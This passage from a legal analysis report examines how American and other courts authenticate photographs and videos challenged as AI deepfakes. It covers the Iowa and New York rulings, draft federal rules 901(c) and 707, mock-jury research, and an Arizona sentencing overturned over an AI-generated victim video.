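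She also asked what would happen to a defendant with a video that proves his alibi. If prosecutors called it a deepfake, he would have to pay an expert or give up his right not to testify. She saw no principled reason to limit the ruling to video, so still photographs would face the same problem.

### State v. Amyda

Iowa's Supreme Court faced a similar problem eight months later. According to Brown's *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026), a woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the hand of the man she identified, Max Amyda. Police never found the device that recorded the video and couldn't trace the file's history.

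Amyda argued that prosecutors could not authenticate the video without an eyewitness or somebody who knew how it came to be recorded. His second argument relied on the best-evidence rule, under which a copy is normally as good as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video.

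The court rejected both arguments on 9 October 2026. Justice Edward Mansfield wrote the unanimous decision, according to LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode*, which collects a law firm's posts on Iowa appeals. Mansfield is also a liaison to the federal evidence committee from its parent committee. The court held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's testimony would support a finding that the video showed what prosecutors claimed. It acknowledged the growing danger from AI but found that speculation alone didn't raise a genuine question about the video.

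| | *Matter of M.S.*, New York | *State v. Amyda*, Iowa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 4–3 to exclude three videos | Unanimous to admit one video |
| Source of the recording | Clips on a hacker's computer, over two years old | A file sent to the woman it showed; device never found |
| Who recognised the details | A police investigator, and the mother from still pictures | The woman herself, in court |
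| Challenge at trial | Gap in custody, possible alteration | Possible AI fabrication |
| What the court required | Proof that dispelled its doubts about the source | Enough for a jury to find the video genuine |

The woman in Iowa had been asleep, so she couldn't say that the event happened. She identified only the room, her body and a hand. Wilson's point about forgers who keep the real details and change the rest applies to her evidence too, so the two courts disagree about principle.

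The facts partly explain the different results. In Iowa, she testified and the defence could question her, whereas nobody who lived in the New York household took the stand. Her knowledge of her own body was also better evidence than an officer's impression of a living room. But Iowa prosecutors knew less about their video's history than Erie County prosecutors knew about theirs. The Iowa court accepted that gap, while the New York court treated its video's history as the main problem.

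Other states have mostly agreed with Iowa. Singas cites a 2024 case that discussed deepfakes, in which Maryland's highest court held that the party offering the evidence need not rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity. In 2019, a Colorado appeal court said that the possibility of forgery doesn't justify strict rules where there is no plausible claim of alteration.

### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

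The federal committee has drafted a rule for such disputes but hasn't approved it. Singas quotes the November 2025 text in her dissent because it puts the burden where she thinks New York should have.

The proponent first authenticates the picture in the ordinary way. If the opponent doesn't mention AI, or says only that AI could have made the picture, the judge admits it without requiring further proof.

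An opponent who wants the proponent to have to prove more must produce evidence that would allow a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the item. Rule 901(a) sets the same modest standard for the proponent. The draft requires this evidence because, according to its explanatory note, a bare allegation shouldn't put the court and the other party to the time and expense of answering it. Capra wrote in 2024 that "it might be a deepfake" has to be "a nonevent".

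If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the image is more likely than not authentic. The judge, rather than the jury, decides this, as under Rule 104(a), and excludes the image if the two sides' evidence is evenly balanced. If the judge admits the image, the jury can still reject it.

The November text sets no deadline for raising the challenge. A proponent who first hears the allegation at trial may no longer be able to find an expert, or may have replaced the phone. Without a notice requirement, judges would have to rely on the deadlines they set before trial for exhibits and expert reports. In the New York federal case that the Federal Judicial Center traced, the party who alleged a deepfake failed because its report was late.

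### The tenant's photograph under both rules

Suppose the tenant's dispute over the mould went to a jury trial under the federal rules. He could authenticate the photograph under Rule 901(a) by testifying that he took it in his bedroom on 3 March and that it shows the wall as it was. What happens next would depend on the evidence the landlord presents.

| The landlord's evidence | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
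| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI could have made this" | Judge admits it; he may try the argument on the jury | Judge admits it without an inquiry |
| His testimony that he saw a clean wall on 3 March | Judge admits it; jury decides whom to believe | Probably the same, because nothing points to AI |
| A dated photograph of the clean wall, and a hidden watermark showing that an AI tool processed the tenant's file | Judge probably admits it; jury decides | Tenant must persuade the judge, who otherwise excludes it |

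On the third set of facts, the tenant might explain that he used ChatGPT to brighten a dark picture. He could produce the unedited original, other pictures from his phone that evening, and the email he sent the landlord the same day. If the judge believed him, the jury would see the photograph and hear about the watermark. If he had sold the phone and kept only the brightened copy, the judge might find a 40% chance that it was genuine and exclude it, although under the present rule the jury would probably have seen it.

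The draft therefore changes the result only when the opponent has real evidence of AI use and the judge thinks the picture probably isn't authentic, but a reasonable juror could think it is. The unsupported claim in the table's first row fails under both rules. The draft would make that explicit and might deter lawyers from making such claims, but federal judges can already dismiss them, as the judge in the Nevada casino case did.

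The draft also applies only to fakes made with generative AI. If the tenant had photographed his neighbour's mouldy wall, or painted the mould in by hand with editing software, the landlord's proof of forgery wouldn't trigger the higher standard unless it also suggested AI. A court could therefore have to determine how a fake was made before deciding which rule applied. The doorbell photographs in *Mendones* could have raised that question.

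### Proposed Rule 707 is about something else

The committee was also working on Rule 707, which concerns evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced. It would apply when a party has no expert witness but offers a machine's conclusion that an expert would normally have to explain, such as a software estimate of a car's speed from a photograph. The judge would admit the conclusion only if it met the reliability standards for expert testimony in Rule 702, which require a sound method properly applied to enough data.

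The two draft rules could both apply in one case. If the landlord offered a detector's score, with no expert to explain it, as evidence that AI had made the mould in the photograph, the photograph would fall under Rule 901(c) and the score under Rule 707. He would have to show that the detector was reliable, and tests on pictures that really circulated offer him little support.

Rule 707 got further in the rulemaking process than the deepfake rule. The judiciary published it for comment in 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at a January 2026 hearing were sceptical.

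### The argument over a new rule

Capra argues for a rule partly because some people allege deepfakes without evidence and partly because federal rules take years to make. A new rule must go through the committee, its parent committee, a public comment period, the Supreme Court and Congress, so if courts wait until convincing forgeries are common, the rule will arrive years late. Discussing the committee's work on AI, Capra said it seemed a good idea to have something "in the bullpen", meaning ready in reserve, according to PYMNTS. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* illustrates the draft as a document in a glass case, to be broken open in an emergency.

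Several judges at the committee's November 2025 meeting asked how often deepfakes arise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. Their questions led to the survey in which 15 judges reported a challenge. A low number supports waiting if the danger is a flood of unfounded claims, but not if the danger is forgeries that nobody challenges.

The evidence scholar Edward Cheng expects jurors to adjust how much they trust recordings as they learn what AI can do, which would make a special rule unnecessary. Parties might then bring more support for their pictures without being required to. But experiments suggest that general warnings make people doubt genuine recordings as well as fake ones. Similarly, Maura Grossman told Thomson Reuters that too many warnings could make jurors "cynical". Such doubt would hurt parties like the tenant, who may have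 no other evidence to support the photograph.

Grossman and Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, proposed a different test. If the opponent showed enough reason to think an electronic item was fabricated, the judge would admit it only if its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. This reverses the balance in Rule 403, which favours admission unless prejudice substantially outweighs value. It lets a judge who can't tell whether a highly damaging video is real consider how much harm a mistake would do. The test's weakness is that the judge must estimate how likely the video is to be genuine before weighing its value, because a fake has no value as evidence and a genuine video may have a great deal.

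Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, wants judges instead of juries to decide authenticity. She argued in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and said the committee had dismissed her idea "out of hand". She submitted a revised proposal to the committee in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* (Delfino, 2025).

Nothing suggests that judges are better than jurors at spotting fakes. In Kamali and colleagues' test, intelligence analysts did little better than the public despite their professional experience. But judges can hear experts and order a party to produce the original file before any juror sees the picture. They can also keep a probable fake from jurors who might be swayed by it even after learning that it was false. However, a judge who wrongly excludes a genuine picture prevents the jury from deciding whether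 it is real, and the party opposing the picture has to fool or persuade only one person.

A 2026 article in the *George Washington Law Review* discusses fakes that no one can detect, which are the hardest case for all the proposals. An opponent who can't point to any trace of forgery can't make the showing that draft Rule 901(c) requires. A judge deciding alone would have no more evidence of forgery than a jury would. The opponent's best hope is usually evidence from outside the picture, such as the pharmacy records in Kentucky or evidence on the proponent's phone.

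Access to that phone may therefore matter more than the standard of proof. Under the draft, an opponent needs evidence of AI use before the judge will inquire, but may need the inquiry to find that evidence. In federal civil cases, a party can demand the original file and sometimes the device before trial, which solves this problem for people with lawyers. Access is harder to get in criminal cases, and the judge in *United States v. Martinez* refused the defendant's request to inspect the wiretap equipment.

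Matthewman, the chief magistrate judge of the federal court in southern Florida, argues that judges need new rules and procedures for challenges to AI evidence. The dissent in *Belt* suggests that they could instead apply the existing rule more strictly. That would not require a rules committee, but judges would differ in how strictly they applied it, and lawyers would have to guess how much proof a photograph needed.

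### Where the federal project stood in late 2026

The committee took no action on the deepfake draft in May 2026, after working on it over six meetings. Discussion continued at a symposium in October. That month IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for American courts to establish whether evidence is genuine. OpenAI sells one of the leading image generators, so its warning about the technology is credible, but it also offers its own watermark checker and so has an interest in which remedy courts choose.

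By early November, work on AI rules had stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. They worried about the burden on litigators, how to define AI, and whether rulemaking was too slow to keep up with the technology. Defining AI is difficult because phone cameras already use machine learning to sharpen and brighten pictures. A rule would have to distinguish that from fabrication, or a landlord could use it to challenge any photo from a tenant's phone.

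If the judiciary shelves the draft, Rule 901(a) will still govern disputed images in federal courts. State courts will keep following their own law, so a video like Amyda's could be admissible in Iowa but not in New York.

### Rules in Louisiana, Canada and England

Since August 2025, Louisiana's code of civil procedure has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known through reasonable diligence, that evidence was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing that fact.

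Checking at this stage costs least, because a lawyer can ask a client for the original file before the other side has spent anything. In a case like Kentucky's, a call to the pharmacy would have exposed the prescription bottle as fake. But the duty does not cover people who represent themselves, as the *Mendones* plaintiffs did, and they are common in the small disputes where a cheap forgery is most profitable. What counts as "reasonable" is also unclear when a lawyer has only a client's word and a picture without visible faults.

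Canada's judges have guidance instead of a new rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the Council's document is not binding and applies existing principles, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination. Canadian law already sets a low threshold for electronic documents, much like Rule 901(a). The Council warns about both forged evidence and the liar's dividend. A judge should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it merely because the technology exists or dismissing it out of hand.

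The guidance refers to two Ontario decisions from 2025, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. In *Medow* the judge recognised that deepfakes are a real and growing problem, but dismissed unsupported claims that somebody had tampered with police body-camera footage. The Iowa court reasoned the same way a year later. The Canadian approach is more flexible than draft Rule 901(c) because a claim doesn't have to meet a fixed threshold before the judge considers it, but parties have less idea in advance of how much evidence they need.

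In ordinary civil cases in England and Wales, a party who receives a document through disclosure, the exchange of evidence before trial, is treated as admitting that it is authentic unless he serves notice that he wants the other side to prove it at trial. Photographs and recordings count as documents. The notice need not include any evidence of forgery, so serving it is easier than making the showing the American draft requires. But it must come before trial, which gives the proponent time to find the phone, the original file or a witness. The rule doesn't apply to small claims, so a tenant suing an English landlord for a modest sum might not learn until the hearing that his photograph is being challenged as AI-made.

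## How do judges and jurors react to images that may be, or are known to be, synthetic?

Once a judge admits a disputed picture, the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides how far to trust it. In a British mock trial, jurors worried more about who had filmed a video than about whether AI had made it. At a sentencing in Arizona, a judge praised a video that he knew AI had made, and an appeals court later threw out the sentence.

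### A mock trial about an airstrike

The TRUE project studies whether deepfakes have weakened trust in "user-generated evidence", meaning recordings that ordinary people make on their own devices. It is led from Swansea University in Wales and funded by UKRI, a British public body. According to UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?*, the project combines a database of trials, experiments with the public and legal professionals, and simulated juries.

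In September 2023 the researchers staged and filmed a fictional criminal trial in London, with a former International Criminal Court judge presiding, according to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors’ trust*. The evidence included a genuine video of an airstrike in Yemen. The team showed the filmed trial to mock jurors, transcribed their deliberations and analysed how they talked about trust.

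In *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, the juries generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses. They mostly discussed whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and deepfakes were not central. But jurors hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it could not testify. The majority of New York's highest court had a similar worry in *Matter of M.S.*, where the hacker who supplied the videos never testified.

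These results are weak evidence about the deepfake defence, the claim that AI made a recording offered against a party. The video was real and experts supported it, so jurors had little reason to doubt it. Jenkins and colleagues don't report the number of jurors or any comparison between juries that heard a deepfake allegation and juries that didn't. A direct test would show many juries the same trial, include the allegation for only half of the juries, and then repeat the experiment without the expert.

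The claim that evidence might be a deepfake has failed in some real cases. One was the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021. The jury convicted him, but it had also heard his son testify against him, so the verdict doesn't show what jurors thought of the claim. Another was a lawsuit against Tesla, in which a party suggested that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake.

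Much of what researchers say about deepfakes and juries is inferred from other settings. The review *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings*, for example, connects documented legal cases with psychological research on memory distortion. Deepfakes produced false memories in the Irish experiment and might do the same in jurors, but the experiment's participants had not heard anybody cross-examine a witness or discussed the evidence with eleven other people.

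### What international judges expect

The project's researchers also interviewed 12 judges of the International Criminal Court, 11 of them still sitting, between October 2022 and March 2025. Nine had heard the word "deepfake", and two of the other three first learned about deepfakes from the study's paperwork, according to McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), in *New evidence, new challenges*. The judges did not expect parties to get genuine footage excluded merely by calling it fake. One said such a challenge needs a reasonable basis, just as a doubt about guilt has to be reasonable.

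The European Court of Human Rights took this approach in 2022, in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia. Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The court accepted an explanation for the second version and held that "potential" fakery fell well short of proof that the picture was fabricated.

The interviews record what judges expect to do, which may differ from what they would do. The interviewers also told at least one judge that it would be rather difficult to make a convincing deepfake of the kind of video used in international trials, which may have made that judge less worried. These judges hear long trials with many witnesses, whereas a judge in a tenancy dispute may have a photograph and two people who contradict each other.

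### Do jurors remember 85% of what they see?

People who warn about fake images in court often cite unreliable figures, which hold that jurors retain 85% of what they see but only 10% of what they hear. If the figures were true, jurors could remember a forged picture longer than almost any testimony against it.

Trial lawyers repeat several versions of the claim. Law360's *Using Demonstrative Evidence in Employment Trials* cites an article by John Selbak for the claim that jurors retain 10% to 20% of spoken material. Teachers have a similar list, which puts the share that people remember at 10% for reading, 20% for hearing, 30% for seeing, and 50% for seeing and hearing together. *Toward Eliminating An Unsupported Statement In Engineering Education Research And Literature* traces the list to a 1967 trade magazine article by Treichler. Genovese, in *The Ten Percent Solution*, calls it an educational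 urban legend and quotes another version that gives 26% for hearing. The 85-and-10 pair looks like another variant, though its exact origin is unclear.

In Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, a teacher of trial advocacy withdrew the claim after using a chart of such figures for years. He had read a 2014 article by Subramony and colleagues, who found no scientific research behind the chart and argued that no experiment could produce such neatly rounded steps. He also quotes a review which found that people's short-term recall is better for spoken information than for the same information presented visually, but that results for long-term recall conflict.

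One genuine result comes close to 85%, but it measures how well people recognise pictures. The psychologist Lionel Standing showed people up to 10,000 pictures for a few seconds each, and they later identified the ones they had seen with 83% accuracy, according to Temple Law's *Vision Science “101” for Trial Advocacy* (2024). Standing paired each old picture with a new one, so guessing would have scored 50%. Recognising a photograph is also much easier than remembering who took it, when, and what someone said about it.

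There is better support for the more modest worry that photographs can make a claim more believable even when they prove nothing, as Groh and colleagues noted. This can happen to jurors with ordinary memories.

### State v. Horcasitas

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. A court set aside the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

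Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the sentencing, and his family played an AI-generated video of him last, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. The video opened with the figure introducing itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", so the courtroom knew it was synthetic. Wales then had the figure forgive Horcasitas and suggest that the two men could have been friends in another life. Her script also described the video as "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been.

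Judge Todd Lang said of Pelkey's AI avatar, "I loved that AI," and added that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He knew that the words came from the family, and told them they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Lang also said that the family had demanded the maximum sentence but that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. He then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

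Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike figure made invented words seem authoritative. Because he had not objected at the sentencing, he had to show a fundamental error, which is harder than showing an ordinary one. The state replied that Wales had been close to her brother and that the video matched something her brother had written. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also stressed that the video was clearly credited to Wales.

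On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. It compared the video with the photographs in *State v. Rose*, an earlier case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his graveside. Those photographs were emotional, but they recorded a real event. The video presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as his own voice, and the judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error". They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. Everyone knew how the video was made, but as Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the problem was that it attributed to Pelkey words he had never said.

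The court had "no question" that the video played a role in the sentence, but acknowledged that the record didn't show exactly how. The manslaughter term was 18 months longer than prosecutors had requested. However, Lang let Horcasitas serve a sentence of more than two years for endangerment at the same time, although prosecutors had wanted the two terms served consecutively, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. Horcasitas therefore faced less total time than prosecutors had sought.

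Although its message was one of forgiveness, the video may have lengthened the sentence by making Pelkey more sympathetic and his death seem a greater loss. But ten people had just spoken about him in person, which could have had the same effect, so the case doesn't show how much the video lengthened the sentence, if at all. It does show that a judge can treat lines he knows a relative wrote as evidence of a dead man's character. Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers made a similar mistake when they relied on a confession they knew was fake.

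Lang himself will impose the new sentence, according to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026). Wales says she is prepared to read the script aloud. Another 10.5-year sentence would suggest that the AI image had added little to the words, though Lang would still remember seeing it.

### Who pays when someone doubts a picture

The mock jurors trusted the airstrike video because experts vouched for it, but the tenant with the photograph of mould probably can't afford an expert. Suppose, with invented figures, that he has an 80% chance of winning $1,000, and that his landlord's allegation that the photograph is an AI fake cuts this to 50% unless he pays an examiner $3,000 to testify. The allegation lowers his expected winnings by $300, so hiring the examiner would lose him money. At these odds, it would be worthwhile only if he were suing for more than $10,000.

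In American federal criminal cases, the government pays for an expert if the defendant can't afford one and the judge agrees that the defence needs one. People in civil disputes rarely get such help. Courts can be short of money too. In *Mendones*, Judge Kolakowski lacked the funding to test the remaining exhibits.

The burden of authentication also depends on who has to prove what. One judge whom McDermott and colleagues interviewed thought that the party relying on a recording should always have to prove it genuine. Another would ask for proof only when there was some doubt, because testing every item would waste time. Under the second approach, a tenant relying on a photograph would have to prove it genuine only if the landlord raised a plausible challenge.

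Provenance records could make it cheaper to prove that an image is authentic, but not for everyone. McDermott and colleagues expect phones with built-in verification to cost more, which could put them out of reach of people in conflict zones. Special apps can record where and when a person took a picture, but many people prefer to share pictures through WhatsApp or social media, which can remove that information.

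If records become common, jurors may start to distrust pictures without them. This is a prediction, not an experimental finding, but such distrust would become more reasonable as more genuine pictures had records. Suppose 2% of the pictures in a court's files are forged and none of the forgeries has a record. If a third of the genuine pictures have records, the chance that a picture without one is forged is about 3%. If 90% of the genuine pictures have records, the chance is about 17%.

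That 17% would be the wrong figure for a tenant whose old phone can't make records, and jurors would need somebody to explain why.

### What a judge can do

A judge can decide before trial whether a deepfake allegation has any support and, if not, bar lawyers from raising it before the jury. This needs no new rule, since lawyers may argue only from the evidence and reasonable inferences from it. In *United States v. Martinez*, the judge instead allowed the defendant to make the argument at trial. A strict limit on unsupported allegations would spare the other side from having to rebut them, but it could also silence a defendant who correctly suspects a forgery and can't access the device that would prove it.

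Judges can also instruct jurors, but little evidence shows that this helps. In an experiment on misinformation in jury deliberations, a judge's instruction didn't change what mock jurors remembered or decided. General warnings about deepfakes made members of the public doubt genuine recordings. Jenkins and colleagues describe another experiment from their project, in which researchers told people how well they had done at spotting deepfake videos. The feedback didn't make them more accurate, but it made them more likely to call later videos fake.

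These findings suggest but do not prove that a judge should avoid telling jurors that AI can fake anything. The judge could instead instruct them to consider who took the picture, whether that person testified, and what other evidence supports it, which they can at least assess.

The National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, has published questions that judges can ask the parties about suspect items. The TRUE project helped write a guide, available in several languages, that covers metadata and context. UKRI reports that everyone who answered a survey after the project's London conference said they understood such evidence better. Conference attendees usually say this, and the survey didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

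In the trial of Al Hassan at the International Criminal Court, the defence challenged videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges found them reliable because a witness recognised some of the locations, one expert independently identified the same places, another analysed the files' dates, and other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes. Two of these four checks required an expert, but a small-claims judge could still use the other two. If a tenant submitted a photo of mould, for example, the judge could ask whether a neighbour had seen it and whether the tenant had other pictures of the room.

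These checks test an image's origin, so they don't help when everyone agrees that the image is synthetic. A simpler remedy, suggested by the Arizona ruling, is for the judge to have the person who wrote the words read them aloud under her own name.
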